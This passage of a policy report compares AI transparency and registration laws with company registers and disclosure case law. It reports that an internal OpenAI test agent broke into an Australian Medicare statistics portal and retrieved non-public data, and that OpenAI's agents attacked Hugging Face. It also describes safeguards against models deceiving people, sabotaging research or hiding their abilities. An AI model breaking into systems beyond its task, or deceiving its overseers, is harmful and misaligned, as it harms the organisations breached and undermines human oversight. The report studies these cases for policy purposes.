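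The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

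Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. According to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, the researchers thought lawyers might advise a company that breaking the law was safer than publishing evidence of bias. If so, the published audits underrepresent bad results.

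In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Each audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and most of the audits reported no ratio below that.

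But many applicants hadn't given their sex or race, so the audit's reassuring conclusion could be wrong even if every number in it was accurate. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of another 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would be 52 out of 150, or about 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69.

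The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits because the city had no central collection. Some companies posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old version. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from the study. An official archive would have prevented these problems at little cost.

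In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's blog. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. The comptroller's summary, reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), found that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Applicants were unlikely to complain about software they didn't know employers were using.

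Frontier AI laws should do better on this point because they cover few companies, and their thresholds depend on revenue and computing power rather than on how much weight a manager gives to a score. OpenAI, for example, could not plausibly claim to be exempt. The New York City problem is more likely to recur with lesser-known laboratories that keep their computing power secret, and with models that only a company's own staff use.

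### The Medicare breach and a late warning

In June 2026, during a test, an internal OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

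The Medicare incident happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

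The agency's security staff saw the email the next afternoon. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. By October the company had accepted that the delay was a mistake. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and told members it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.

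SB 53 was already in force, but on the public facts it probably didn't require a report. Like New York's act, it requires a report of a loss of control only if death or injury results, and of deception only if a model deceives its own developer, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). This agent defeated the Australian portal's security, but nothing in the released timeline suggests it deceived OpenAI.

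A filing duty with a broader definition would have helped with some of the delay.

| Stage | Time taken | What a filing duty could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days | Nothing by itself, because the deadline starts when the company learns of the incident |
| Internal record to email | 29 days | California's deadline would allow 15 days and New York's 72 hours |
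| Email to first reading | About 36 hours | The law could name an office that must receive and read such reports |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Very little, because the delay was inside the government |

California's deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia, but the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53's incident rule doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose computers its model broke into, so the portal could have stayed open to the same attack. Australia would have needed its own law, or an arrangement for California to pass the warning on.

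The longest delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. Only better monitoring could have shortened it, and monitoring on this scale is expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. By the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A law that sets a disclosure deadline from the time of discovery but doesn't require monitoring gives companies a slight incentive not to look for incidents.

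A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. Australian law requires organisations to notify the privacy regulator of serious data breaches, but in 117 of 165 cases over seven years, Services Australia did so 50 or more days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI was quicker, at 29 days, although it had no such duty to report AI incidents. The comparison is imperfect, since many of the agency's breaches involved customers whom fraudsters had tricked into giving away their login details, but it suggests that reporting deadlines need to be enforced.

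The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI supports. To enforce a deadline, officials would need to know when the company discovered the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline usually starts at discovery, but its act requires reports to give the date of the incident, not the date of discovery. A company could therefore report two months late without the delay showing on the form. Asking for both dates and the internal record that supports them would be an easy improvement.

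### Did OpenAI break its own safety rules?

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

OpenAI's framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

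OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its reading in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The dispute depends on two questions:

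1. Does the framework require the safeguards for every model with a high cybersecurity rating? If it does, and OpenAI left them out, the company broke its own rule.
2. If autonomy is also necessary, did GPT-5.3-Codex have it? OpenAI's tests and internal experts found that it didn't, but the company admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and uses substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

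A court could answer the first question by reading the framework. The second requires technical judgement, and experts could honestly disagree.

SB 53's good-faith defence might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, if its reading of the requirements was honest and reasonable. But the defence covers only false statements, not the separate duty to follow the framework, so OpenAI could still owe a penalty for failing to comply.

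The complaint shows that publication can be useful even before officials act. The Midas Project noticed the possible breach by comparing the framework with the safety report, both of which were public. This method is limited because the group couldn't see what OpenAI had done internally, and it works best when companies make specific promises.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. A search in November 2026 found no official ruling on the complaint.

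### States go to court

Two states have sued OpenAI over what it told the public about safety. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The state alleges that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Florida is suing under its general law against deceptive business practices, which shows that a state can challenge a safety claim without a special AI law.

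California's case against OpenAI grew out of security incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 15 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

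These are allegations, and the search found no fine or judgment against a frontier developer for a false safety statement. The lack of penalties is weak evidence that developers have been honest, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and investigators usually need internal documents to prove that a company's account of its tests was false. If the two cases proceed, the states can demand those documents and question employees under oath, which the Midas Project could not do.

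## How do AI registers compare with existing company registers?

The AI registers in New York and in the FRONTIER Act work much like ordinary company registers. Developers supply their names, addresses and owners, and neither text requires an official to check these details. For generations, British officials took company filings on trust, until Parliament gave them the power in 2023 to question what companies filed. Britain's experience is a useful guide to the problems that arise when nobody checks a register, and to how far checks can fix them.

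### Britain's register before the reforms

Companies House, a government agency, keeps records on about 5 million British companies. Anyone can look up a company's directors, registered address and accounts for free, as well as its "people with significant control" (PSCs), who are mostly people owning more than a quarter of it. Banks, suppliers and credit agencies rely on this information. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) values it at £1 billion to £3 billion a year.

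Companies House used to check the form of a filing but not its truth. The registrar had to accept any document that had the required contents, format and authentication. An official who suspected that a director didn't exist could do little to keep the name off the register. *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, describes the old registrar as a "passive gatekeeper of information". Chambers and Partners' *Companies House identity verification and economic crime compliance obligations* explains that the system's accessibility and speed made companies easy to set up, but also left the register open to fraudsters.

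The clean-up gives some idea of how much was wrong. By the end of March 2026, Companies House had:

- removed 151,000 registered office addresses in its work against address misuse;
- removed 119,000 addresses of directors and other officers, and 95,200 addresses of PSCs;
- redacted 77,900 incorporation documents that used someone's personal data without consent;
- removed 22,900 documents altogether.

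When a fraudster registers a company at a stranger's house, the false address can damage the stranger's credit rating and lead to demands that they pay the company's debts.

Some false filings were part of large operations. Three linked firms helped overseas clients register more than 11,000 British companies, many at a single address where the post piled up. Five other companies with no genuine business filed accounts claiming turnovers of up to £642 million, and named reputable accountants and solicitors as their auditors without telling them.

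The High Court closed the firms in both cases, and in September 2026 it wound up seven more companies with apparently false auditor details. The seven seemed unrelated on the register, according to The Sovereign Group's *Seven Linked UK Companies Shut Down After Joint Companies House Investigation* (2026). Investigators connected them through similar incorporation histories, name changes and business descriptions. The audit firms that the companies had named denied doing the audits.

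### The power to ask questions

The 2023 reform gave the registrar new objectives. One is to ensure that the records don't give the public a false or misleading impression, according to the law-firm briefing *ECCTA company law reforms*. The registrar can now query a filing, reject it or remove it later.

If a company files accounts as dormant (meaning it has had no significant transactions) but its website is taking orders, Companies House can send a formal query that the company must answer. Depending on whether and how the company answers, officials can correct the entry, add a public note, prosecute or start removing the company from the register. Companies House has tested this power on dormant companies because criminals use that status to hide their activity.

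If a company misuses an address, the registrar replaces it with Companies House's own. The company must then provide a proper address or be struck off the register, at which point it ceases to exist. A faster striking-off process applies to companies registered on a false basis, and 920 companies entered it in the year to March 2026.

A milder measure is to add a public note to a company's entry. Companies House had done this to 1,060 companies by March 2026, in some cases because the company had ignored a formal query. A supplier checking a new customer can see the note and ask for payment in advance, even if officials never take the case further.

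### Who is behind the company?

Since 18 November 2025, directors and PSCs have had to prove their identity. They can do this free through a government website, or through an accountant or other authorised provider, which may charge. Each person then uses a personal code to link their identity to every company they direct or control. A new company can't register until its directors have proved their identity. Existing directors had to do so by the time their company filed its next confirmation statement, a yearly filing that confirms the company's details are up to date.

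About 90% of live companies had complied with the UK's identity verification requirement by November 2026, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) gives a more exact figure of 88.1%, with another 11.4% on a path to compliance or enforcement.

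An identity check shows that a director is a real person, but not that they run the company. Someone with a genuine passport can lend their name to a business that someone else controls. Companies House lists such "front directors" among the common forms of abuse, along with corporate service providers helping criminals. By March 2026 it had suspended 74 authorised providers and ended the authorisation of 56 others.

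According to Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026), Companies House also postponed identity checks until at least November 2026 for people who file documents for a company. Checks on companies that act as directors of other companies will come later, with no date set.

The first UK convictions for acting as an unverified director, or allowing someone else to, came in September 2026. One director had signed company accounts while unverified and completed the check about nine months late, shortly before appearing in court. A fellow director had verified his own identity but was convicted of failing to stop her from acting. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) reports fines of £80 to £307, plus costs, for the three people convicted. There were also 131 convictions for failing to file a confirmation statement, with fines averaging £250.

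Those sums would probably not deter a criminal, though a conviction and the risk of disqualification might matter more to an honest director. Brodies' *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026) points out that a director's failure to verify also doesn't invalidate anything the director or company has done. A bank that lent to the company can still enforce the loan, for example.

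### Two offences for false filings

Before the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, prosecutors had to prove that someone had filed false information knowingly or recklessly. The Act replaced this offence with two new ones.

The section of the Companies Act headed *False statements* makes it a basic offence, punishable by a fine, to file something "misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular" without a reasonable excuse. Doing this knowingly is an aggravated offence under *Companies Act 2006, Section 1112A*, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Better Regulation's *False statements* reproduces a matching offence, with the same maximum sentence, for Britain's register of overseas companies that own land.

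Suppose a British company leaves a major owner off the register. If the owner had sent it forged papers, the company would probably have a reasonable excuse. If a clerk had never asked who owned the shares, the company probably wouldn't have one, and prosecutors could bring the basic charge without proving that anyone had lied. A finance director who hid the owner on purpose could go to prison.

New York's daily fine for a false register entry is the same whether the cause is bad luck, carelessness or fraud. Britain's approach is better for ownership records because it distinguishes between these causes. It is also slower, since each case needs a court.

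### Is the British register more accurate now?

The reform probably made the register more accurate, but proving this would require the share of false entries before and after the reform, which nobody has published.

The best evidence is that people have corrected their own details. Identity checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. In the week before the checks became compulsory, Companies House accepted 18,500 changes to directors' details, 68% more than a year earlier. In the following months, applications to close companies were up 24%. The deadline seems to have made many people check entries they had neglected.

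The enforcement figures are harder to interpret. Plenitude Consulting's *UK ECCTA 2023* (2025) reports that Companies House's work to query and remove bad information affected 100,400 entities in the year to March 2025. A year later, it counted about 158,000 companies in its compliance work. Between April and October 2026, it took 138,000 actions against abuse, affecting 73,000 corporate bodies, and stopped more than 2,700 suspicious new companies from registering. These totals don't all count the same thing, and a rise could mean more fraud, better detection or more staff.

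In February 2026, 86% of businesses agreed that the reforms would make Companies House data easier to trust, but a business can trust a register that is still full of errors, so surveys can't replace checks of the register's accuracy. Hillier Hopkins' *Has Companies House ID verification worked?* says it is too early to tell, and that the powers to query, reject and remove filings may matter as much as the identity checks.

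Companies House could settle the question fairly cheaply by picking 1,000 companies at random each year, visiting their addresses, contacting their directors and publishing the error rate. If the share of wrong addresses fell from 8% to 5% over two years, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers in the Gujarat pollution experiment similarly repeated a sample of auditors' readings.

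### Delaware records very little

The United States has no equivalent of Companies House, because companies register with a state. Delaware is the most popular choice for large businesses, and it requires less information than Britain does. A new corporation gives its name and authorised shares, and names a registered agent in the state who can accept legal papers. Each year it files a report naming its directors, one officer and its main place of business. It doesn't have to name its shareholders. A limited liability company, a simpler form of business, doesn't have to name its owners or managers.

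Whoever signs a Delaware corporate filing affirms under penalty of perjury that the facts in it are true, but officials don't normally check those facts. If a corporation stops filing its reports and paying its annual tax, it loses its "good standing" with the state and eventually its charter.

Good standing means that a company is up to date with its paperwork and taxes, though the term sounds like praise for how the company behaves. If Brackwater had incorporated in Delaware, it could be in good standing on the day it released a dangerous model.

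### A national ownership register that lost its American companies

Congress tried to fill the ownership gap in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act. Companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. The register was confidential and meant mainly for law enforcement agencies and banks. When reporting began in January 2024, FinCEN expected the register to cover about 32 million companies.

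Opponents of beneficial ownership reporting objected to the paperwork and heavy penalties and worried about data security, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (2026). CU Times' *Treasury Suspends BOI Reporting* (2025) reported that the Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would not enforce penalties against domestic companies. An interim rule then removed those companies' duty to report.

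The exemption became permanent in August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they can leave out American owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the data Americans have already supplied (Aschettino, *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*).

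Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) warns that these changes may not be permanent for domestic companies. Congress hasn't repealed the act, so a later administration could write a new rule, though it would have to collect the deleted information again.

FinCEN made the whole change through its own rules, without a vote in Congress. A federal AI register could shrink similarly if the Under Secretary raised the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. However, the bill requires the thresholds to still cover developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and a court could enforce that requirement.

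Most objections to the ownership register have little force against an AI register. The Corporate Transparency Act applied mainly to small businesses because it exempted companies with an American office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in US sales. Brackwater would have been exempt from the start. New York wants owners' names from the kind of company the federal register exempted, and it sets the threshold at a 5% stake instead of 25%. A business with $800 million in revenue can afford to compile that list.

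### EDGAR holds statements as well as names

EDGAR is the online filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges use it to publish annual and quarterly reports. They also use it to report major events, such as a change of auditor, usually within four business days. Of the registers compared here, EDGAR is the most similar to a register of safety claims, because companies largely file their own accounts of their condition and risks.

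A company's chief executive and finance chief certify its annual report, an outside auditor examines the accounts, and SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If the staff find something unclear, they send the company a letter asking for an explanation or a correction, and later publish the letter and the reply on EDGAR, where investors can read both.

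A company that discovers a mistake in an EDGAR filing submits an amendment, and the original stays in the system with its date. Frontier developers publish their frameworks on their own websites, where old versions can disappear. Alphabet and Meta, which both build AI models, already file their financial reports on EDGAR, so keeping a dated copy of one more document would not be an unfamiliar burden for them.

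The SEC does not vouch for the companies that register with it. American law makes it illegal to tell an investor that registration means the SEC has approved a security or found the filing accurate. A prospectus, the document that offers shares for sale, must carry a notice that the SEC has done neither. New York could copy this rule almost word for word for developers who advertise their place on its AI register.

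### The FDA's list of device makers

In medical device regulation, a company register works alongside a separate safety check. Manufacturers register with the FDA, the US regulator, every year and list the devices they make. The law forbids them to present registration as approval, but people still confuse the two. The FDA doesn't issue registration certificates, and it has warned the public about private firms that sell official-looking ones.

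If a medical device needs FDA clearance or approval before sale, its listing must include the number of that decision. Hospitals can then distinguish devices the FDA has reviewed from those whose makers have only registered. An AI register could similarly show the dates of a developer's registration and last audit separately. It would currently have no entry for official review of the model, because no American law requires such a review.

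The FDA also keeps a database of harm from medical devices, to which health workers, manufacturers and patients contribute, according to McKernon and colleagues. They describe another US register, for products containing nuclear material, which records each product's design, radiation safety and limits on use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the manufacturers. The nuclear register is much closer to a register of safety claims than New York's list of developers is, and it depends on staff who understand radiation.

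### The registers side by side

The first table shows what each register contains and who looks at it. EDGAR's row covers listed companies, its main users.

| Register | Who files | What they file | Who checks it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Large frontier developers | Identity, offices, owners, contacts | No required check | At least a list of filers |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Large frontier developers | Identity, offices, owners, contacts | No required check | At least a list of filers |
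| Companies House | British companies | Directors, main owners, address, accounts | The registrar can query and reject; directors and PSCs prove their identity | Most of it, but not home addresses in most cases |
| Delaware | Corporations formed there | Name, agent, directors, main office | Officials check form, not truth | Basic details free, copies for a fee |
| FinCEN ownership register | Some foreign companies | Owners and controllers who are not US persons | No routine check of truth | Nothing |
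| EDGAR | Listed companies | Accounts, risks, major events | Outside auditors and SEC staff | Nearly everything |
| FDA device register | Device makers and importers | Facilities and products | Inspectors; separate review for many devices | A searchable database |

The second covers renewal and penalties.

| Register | Renewal | Penalty for a false entry | Consequence of not filing |
|---|---|---|---|
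| New York | Every two years, or after a material change | $1,000 a day | Unlawful to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model; $1,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Every year, or by the date of a material change | $10,000 a day | The same ban; $10,000 a day; possible court order |
| Companies House | Every year, with updates in between | A fine, or up to two years in prison if deliberate | Fines, prosecution, removal from the register |
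| Delaware | Every year | Prosecution for perjury | Late fee, then loss of good standing and of the charter |
| FinCEN ownership register | After a change | Daily fines and up to two years in prison, if wilful | The same, if wilful |
| EDGAR | Every quarter and year | Fines, investor lawsuits, prison if wilful | Fines; the SEC can stop trading in the shares |
| FDA device register | Every year | Prosecution for a deliberate lie to a federal agency | The devices count as misbranded and the FDA can have them seized |

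The AI registers are unusually strict with unregistered developers. A British company that files late can generally keep trading while officials send reminders, whereas New York forbids an unregistered developer from running a frontier model. Apart from the detailed list of owners, the information the AI registers require is closer to what Delaware requires than to what EDGAR does.

### Few filers, harder questions

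Companies House has too many companies to examine each one. Its compliance work involved 158,000 companies, but in the year to March 2026 it referred only 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates company misconduct, and 19 investigations followed.

An AI register is small enough for officials to examine every entry. If eight developers registered in New York and an official spent two weeks on each disclosure statement, one person could finish in about four months. Examining 5 million British companies as closely would take more than 200,000 officials a year. New York's office would have time to call every contact, visit every address and ask each investment fund for proof of its stake.

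New York's office wouldn't gain much from copying Britain's identity checks, because nobody doubts that a developer with $500 million in revenue exists. The power to send a formal query would be more useful. The disclosure section of New York's act requires each developer to name a contact for questions but sets no deadline for answering them. The office might be able to set a deadline by regulation and add a public note if a developer didn't answer.

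Yearly confirmation would also be easy to adopt. A New York developer whose details haven't changed can go two years without reporting anything, so an official can't tell whether its information is still accurate or out of date. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers review their entries twice a year and either update or confirm them.

The forged audits in Britain suggest that auditors should file their reports directly. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the developer would send its own compliance audit to the Under Secretary, while an IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Brackwater is unlikely to invent an auditor, but it could redact too much or send a draft that the auditor later changed. Direct filing would prevent both at no cost.

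Britain has one unusually strong way to make overseas companies register. Those that own British land can't easily sell it, lease it or borrow against it until they have registered their owners, and 33,140 had done so by March 2026. Fines have been less dependable. Companies House issued 445 penalties worth £23 million for failing to register, then reversed, waived or wrote off 144. The restriction works better because buyers and lenders have their own reasons to check. McKernon and colleagues propose the same approach for AI, in which customers would check that a model is registered before using it.

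Having few filers helps much less with checking claims about safety. An official can confirm Brackwater's address with a visit and its owners with a few days of correspondence. An auditor could get the access to records and staff needed to find out whether the company ran all six of its biological-weapons tests. Months of research might not establish whether Heron could help someone build such a weapon. Even New York's new research centre, with about ten scientists for each of eight developers, would find that a disclosure statement contains nothing about Heron to test.

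## Should filing be compulsory, and how much should be public?

New York and California already make large developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports. For those documents, a legislature only has to decide whether to leave them on company websites or also make developers send a dated copy to a public office. To file, Brackwater would have to do little more than email a document it has already written.

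The harder disputes are about what else a law may force a developer to write down, and which government may demand it.

### What compulsion adds

The New York Legislature gave its reasons for requiring disclosure in the findings of the RAISE Act. It wrote that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient". Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index range from 14 to 95 out of 100, which supports this finding. Voluntary disclosure also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage, because they give critics and rivals much more material than secretive companies do. A common disclosure requirement removes that disadvantage.

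One official collection would also spare researchers the kind of search that New York City's scattered hiring-software audits required.

The best argument for filing is that it creates a fixed record of what the developer claimed. An attorney general who sues over a false claim can then start by showing that it was false, without first having to prove what was on the developer's website on release day.

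These benefits matter more for a register of claims than for a register of names, since officials can already find the best-known developers.

### Cost, false comfort and the road to licensing

Opponents of state AI rules usually start with cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, argued at a Washington panel that inconsistent state requirements could hurt smaller businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In 2025, the CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

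That estimate covers state AI laws in general, including rules for businesses that only use AI, so it is weak evidence about the cost of frontier filings. Small businesses don't train models with 10^26 operations. Suppose a year's filings took 2,000 hours of staff time at $300 an hour, or $600,000. That would be 0.075% of Brackwater's revenue. For Tarn Research, the laboratory with almost no customers, it would be about 9% of yearly revenue but only 0.06% of yearly spending on AI. Any developer that can pay for a frontier training run can also afford to file, and the cost of the training run is a far bigger barrier to newcomers.

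Compulsory filing can also take time away from testing, because the people best able to summarise Heron's tests are the people who run them. A legislature can limit this by accepting documents that companies already write, as New York does with system cards.

Another objection is that the public will mistake an entry in a register for approval, as people do with medical device makers. A rule like the FDA's, which bars device makers from advertising registration as approval, would help. Compulsory filing would also cause less confusion than a voluntary list, because a company can't use its entry to stand out if all its large competitors have one too.

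Critics also fear that a filing duty will turn into a licensing requirement. This fear is reasonable because Hadfield and colleagues presented registration as a step that could lead to licensing, and New York already forbids large developers to operate without a current statement. A legislature that doesn't want licensing can require the office to accept any complete filing, whatever the model's risks. Officials would then need a new law to turn the register into a licensing system.

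The strongest objection is duplication, because more states could pass filing laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and Keith reports that its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. If ten states each required a quarterly risk summary in their own format, Brackwater would have to write 40 a year. If the states agreed on a format, it could write four and send each one to all ten states.

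Schruers gave the panel the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do it. Frontier filing laws are easier to reconcile, because an incident report that meets the shortest deadline also meets the others.

### When does a disclosure law violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, and it protects companies too. American courts judge disclosure laws by one of three tests, depending on what kind of speech the law requires:

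- **Zauderer**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, is the easiest for a government to pass. It allows required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they are not unjustified or unduly burdensome.
- **Central Hudson**, a form of "intermediate scrutiny", applies to other commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.
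- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most compelled speech that isn't commercial. The government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has challenged a California law under these rules. The law, AB 2013, makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, such as who owns the data and whether it includes personal information. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law modest on its face but the lawsuit worth following for its constitutional arguments.

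In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints, but the judge found nothing in the law's wording to suggest that.

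The judge thought AB 2013 might pass the Zauderer test, but applied the stricter Central Hudson test because the Supreme Court has seldom used Zauderer outside cases on misleading advertising. Even then, he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would win later if the evidence showed that such general summaries are of little use to consumers.

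xAI also argued that publishing the summaries would reveal trade secrets, and that forcing it to do so would take its property without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that the judge found its account of those secrets too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody can comply safely.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported the state's side on the speech claim. Its announcement, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing on 18 November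 the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### A climate case that may decide what AI developers must file

On 9 November the same appeals court ruled on two California climate laws in a case brought by business groups. The court distinguished facts about a company's own conduct from predictions and judgements, a distinction that matters just as much for AI safety filings.

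The court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It applied intermediate scrutiny and found that investors had a use for the figures. But it held that the state probably can't make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, because those figures describe other people's conduct and often rest on estimates.

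The court also rejected a duty to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, finding that it failed strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these reports would have required predictions about future legislation, lawsuits and reputational harm, along with value judgements on a politically contested subject.

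| What a law might make Brackwater report | Closest climate disclosure | The court's preliminary view of the climate disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests it ran on Heron, when, and the scores | A company's own emissions and those from energy it buys | California may require it |
| What customers do with products built on Heron | Emissions of suppliers and customers | Probably unconstitutional |
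| How likely Heron is to contribute to a catastrophe, and whether that risk is acceptable | Climate-related financial risk | Probably unconstitutional |

The comparison in the last row is the least certain. A state could argue that Heron's risks are facts about a product Brackwater sells, so customers need to know them more than investors need a company's guess about future climate laws. Brackwater could answer that experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk, and that the state is making it take a position.

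If the ruling stands, judges are more likely to let a legislature require the detailed certificate for Heron than the vague one. The detailed certificate states a fact about the company's own conduct ("Brackwater ran six tests between 11 January and 19 February"), while the vague one ("Heron is safe and poses no catastrophic risk") is much closer to the opinions that the court protected. Investigators can also check a statement of completed tests and scores.

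The climate ruling is awkward for people who prefer disclosure because it is milder than regulation. The risk reports failed partly because California could have regulated emissions directly. By the same logic, a court could tell a state that wants safer AI models to set safety requirements for them instead of making developers write about risk.

The court also found no good evidence for California's claim that companies routinely misled people about the climate. New York's act cites no evidence for its finding that AI disclosures are inconsistent. A state that expects a lawsuit should collect evidence for such claims before passing its law.

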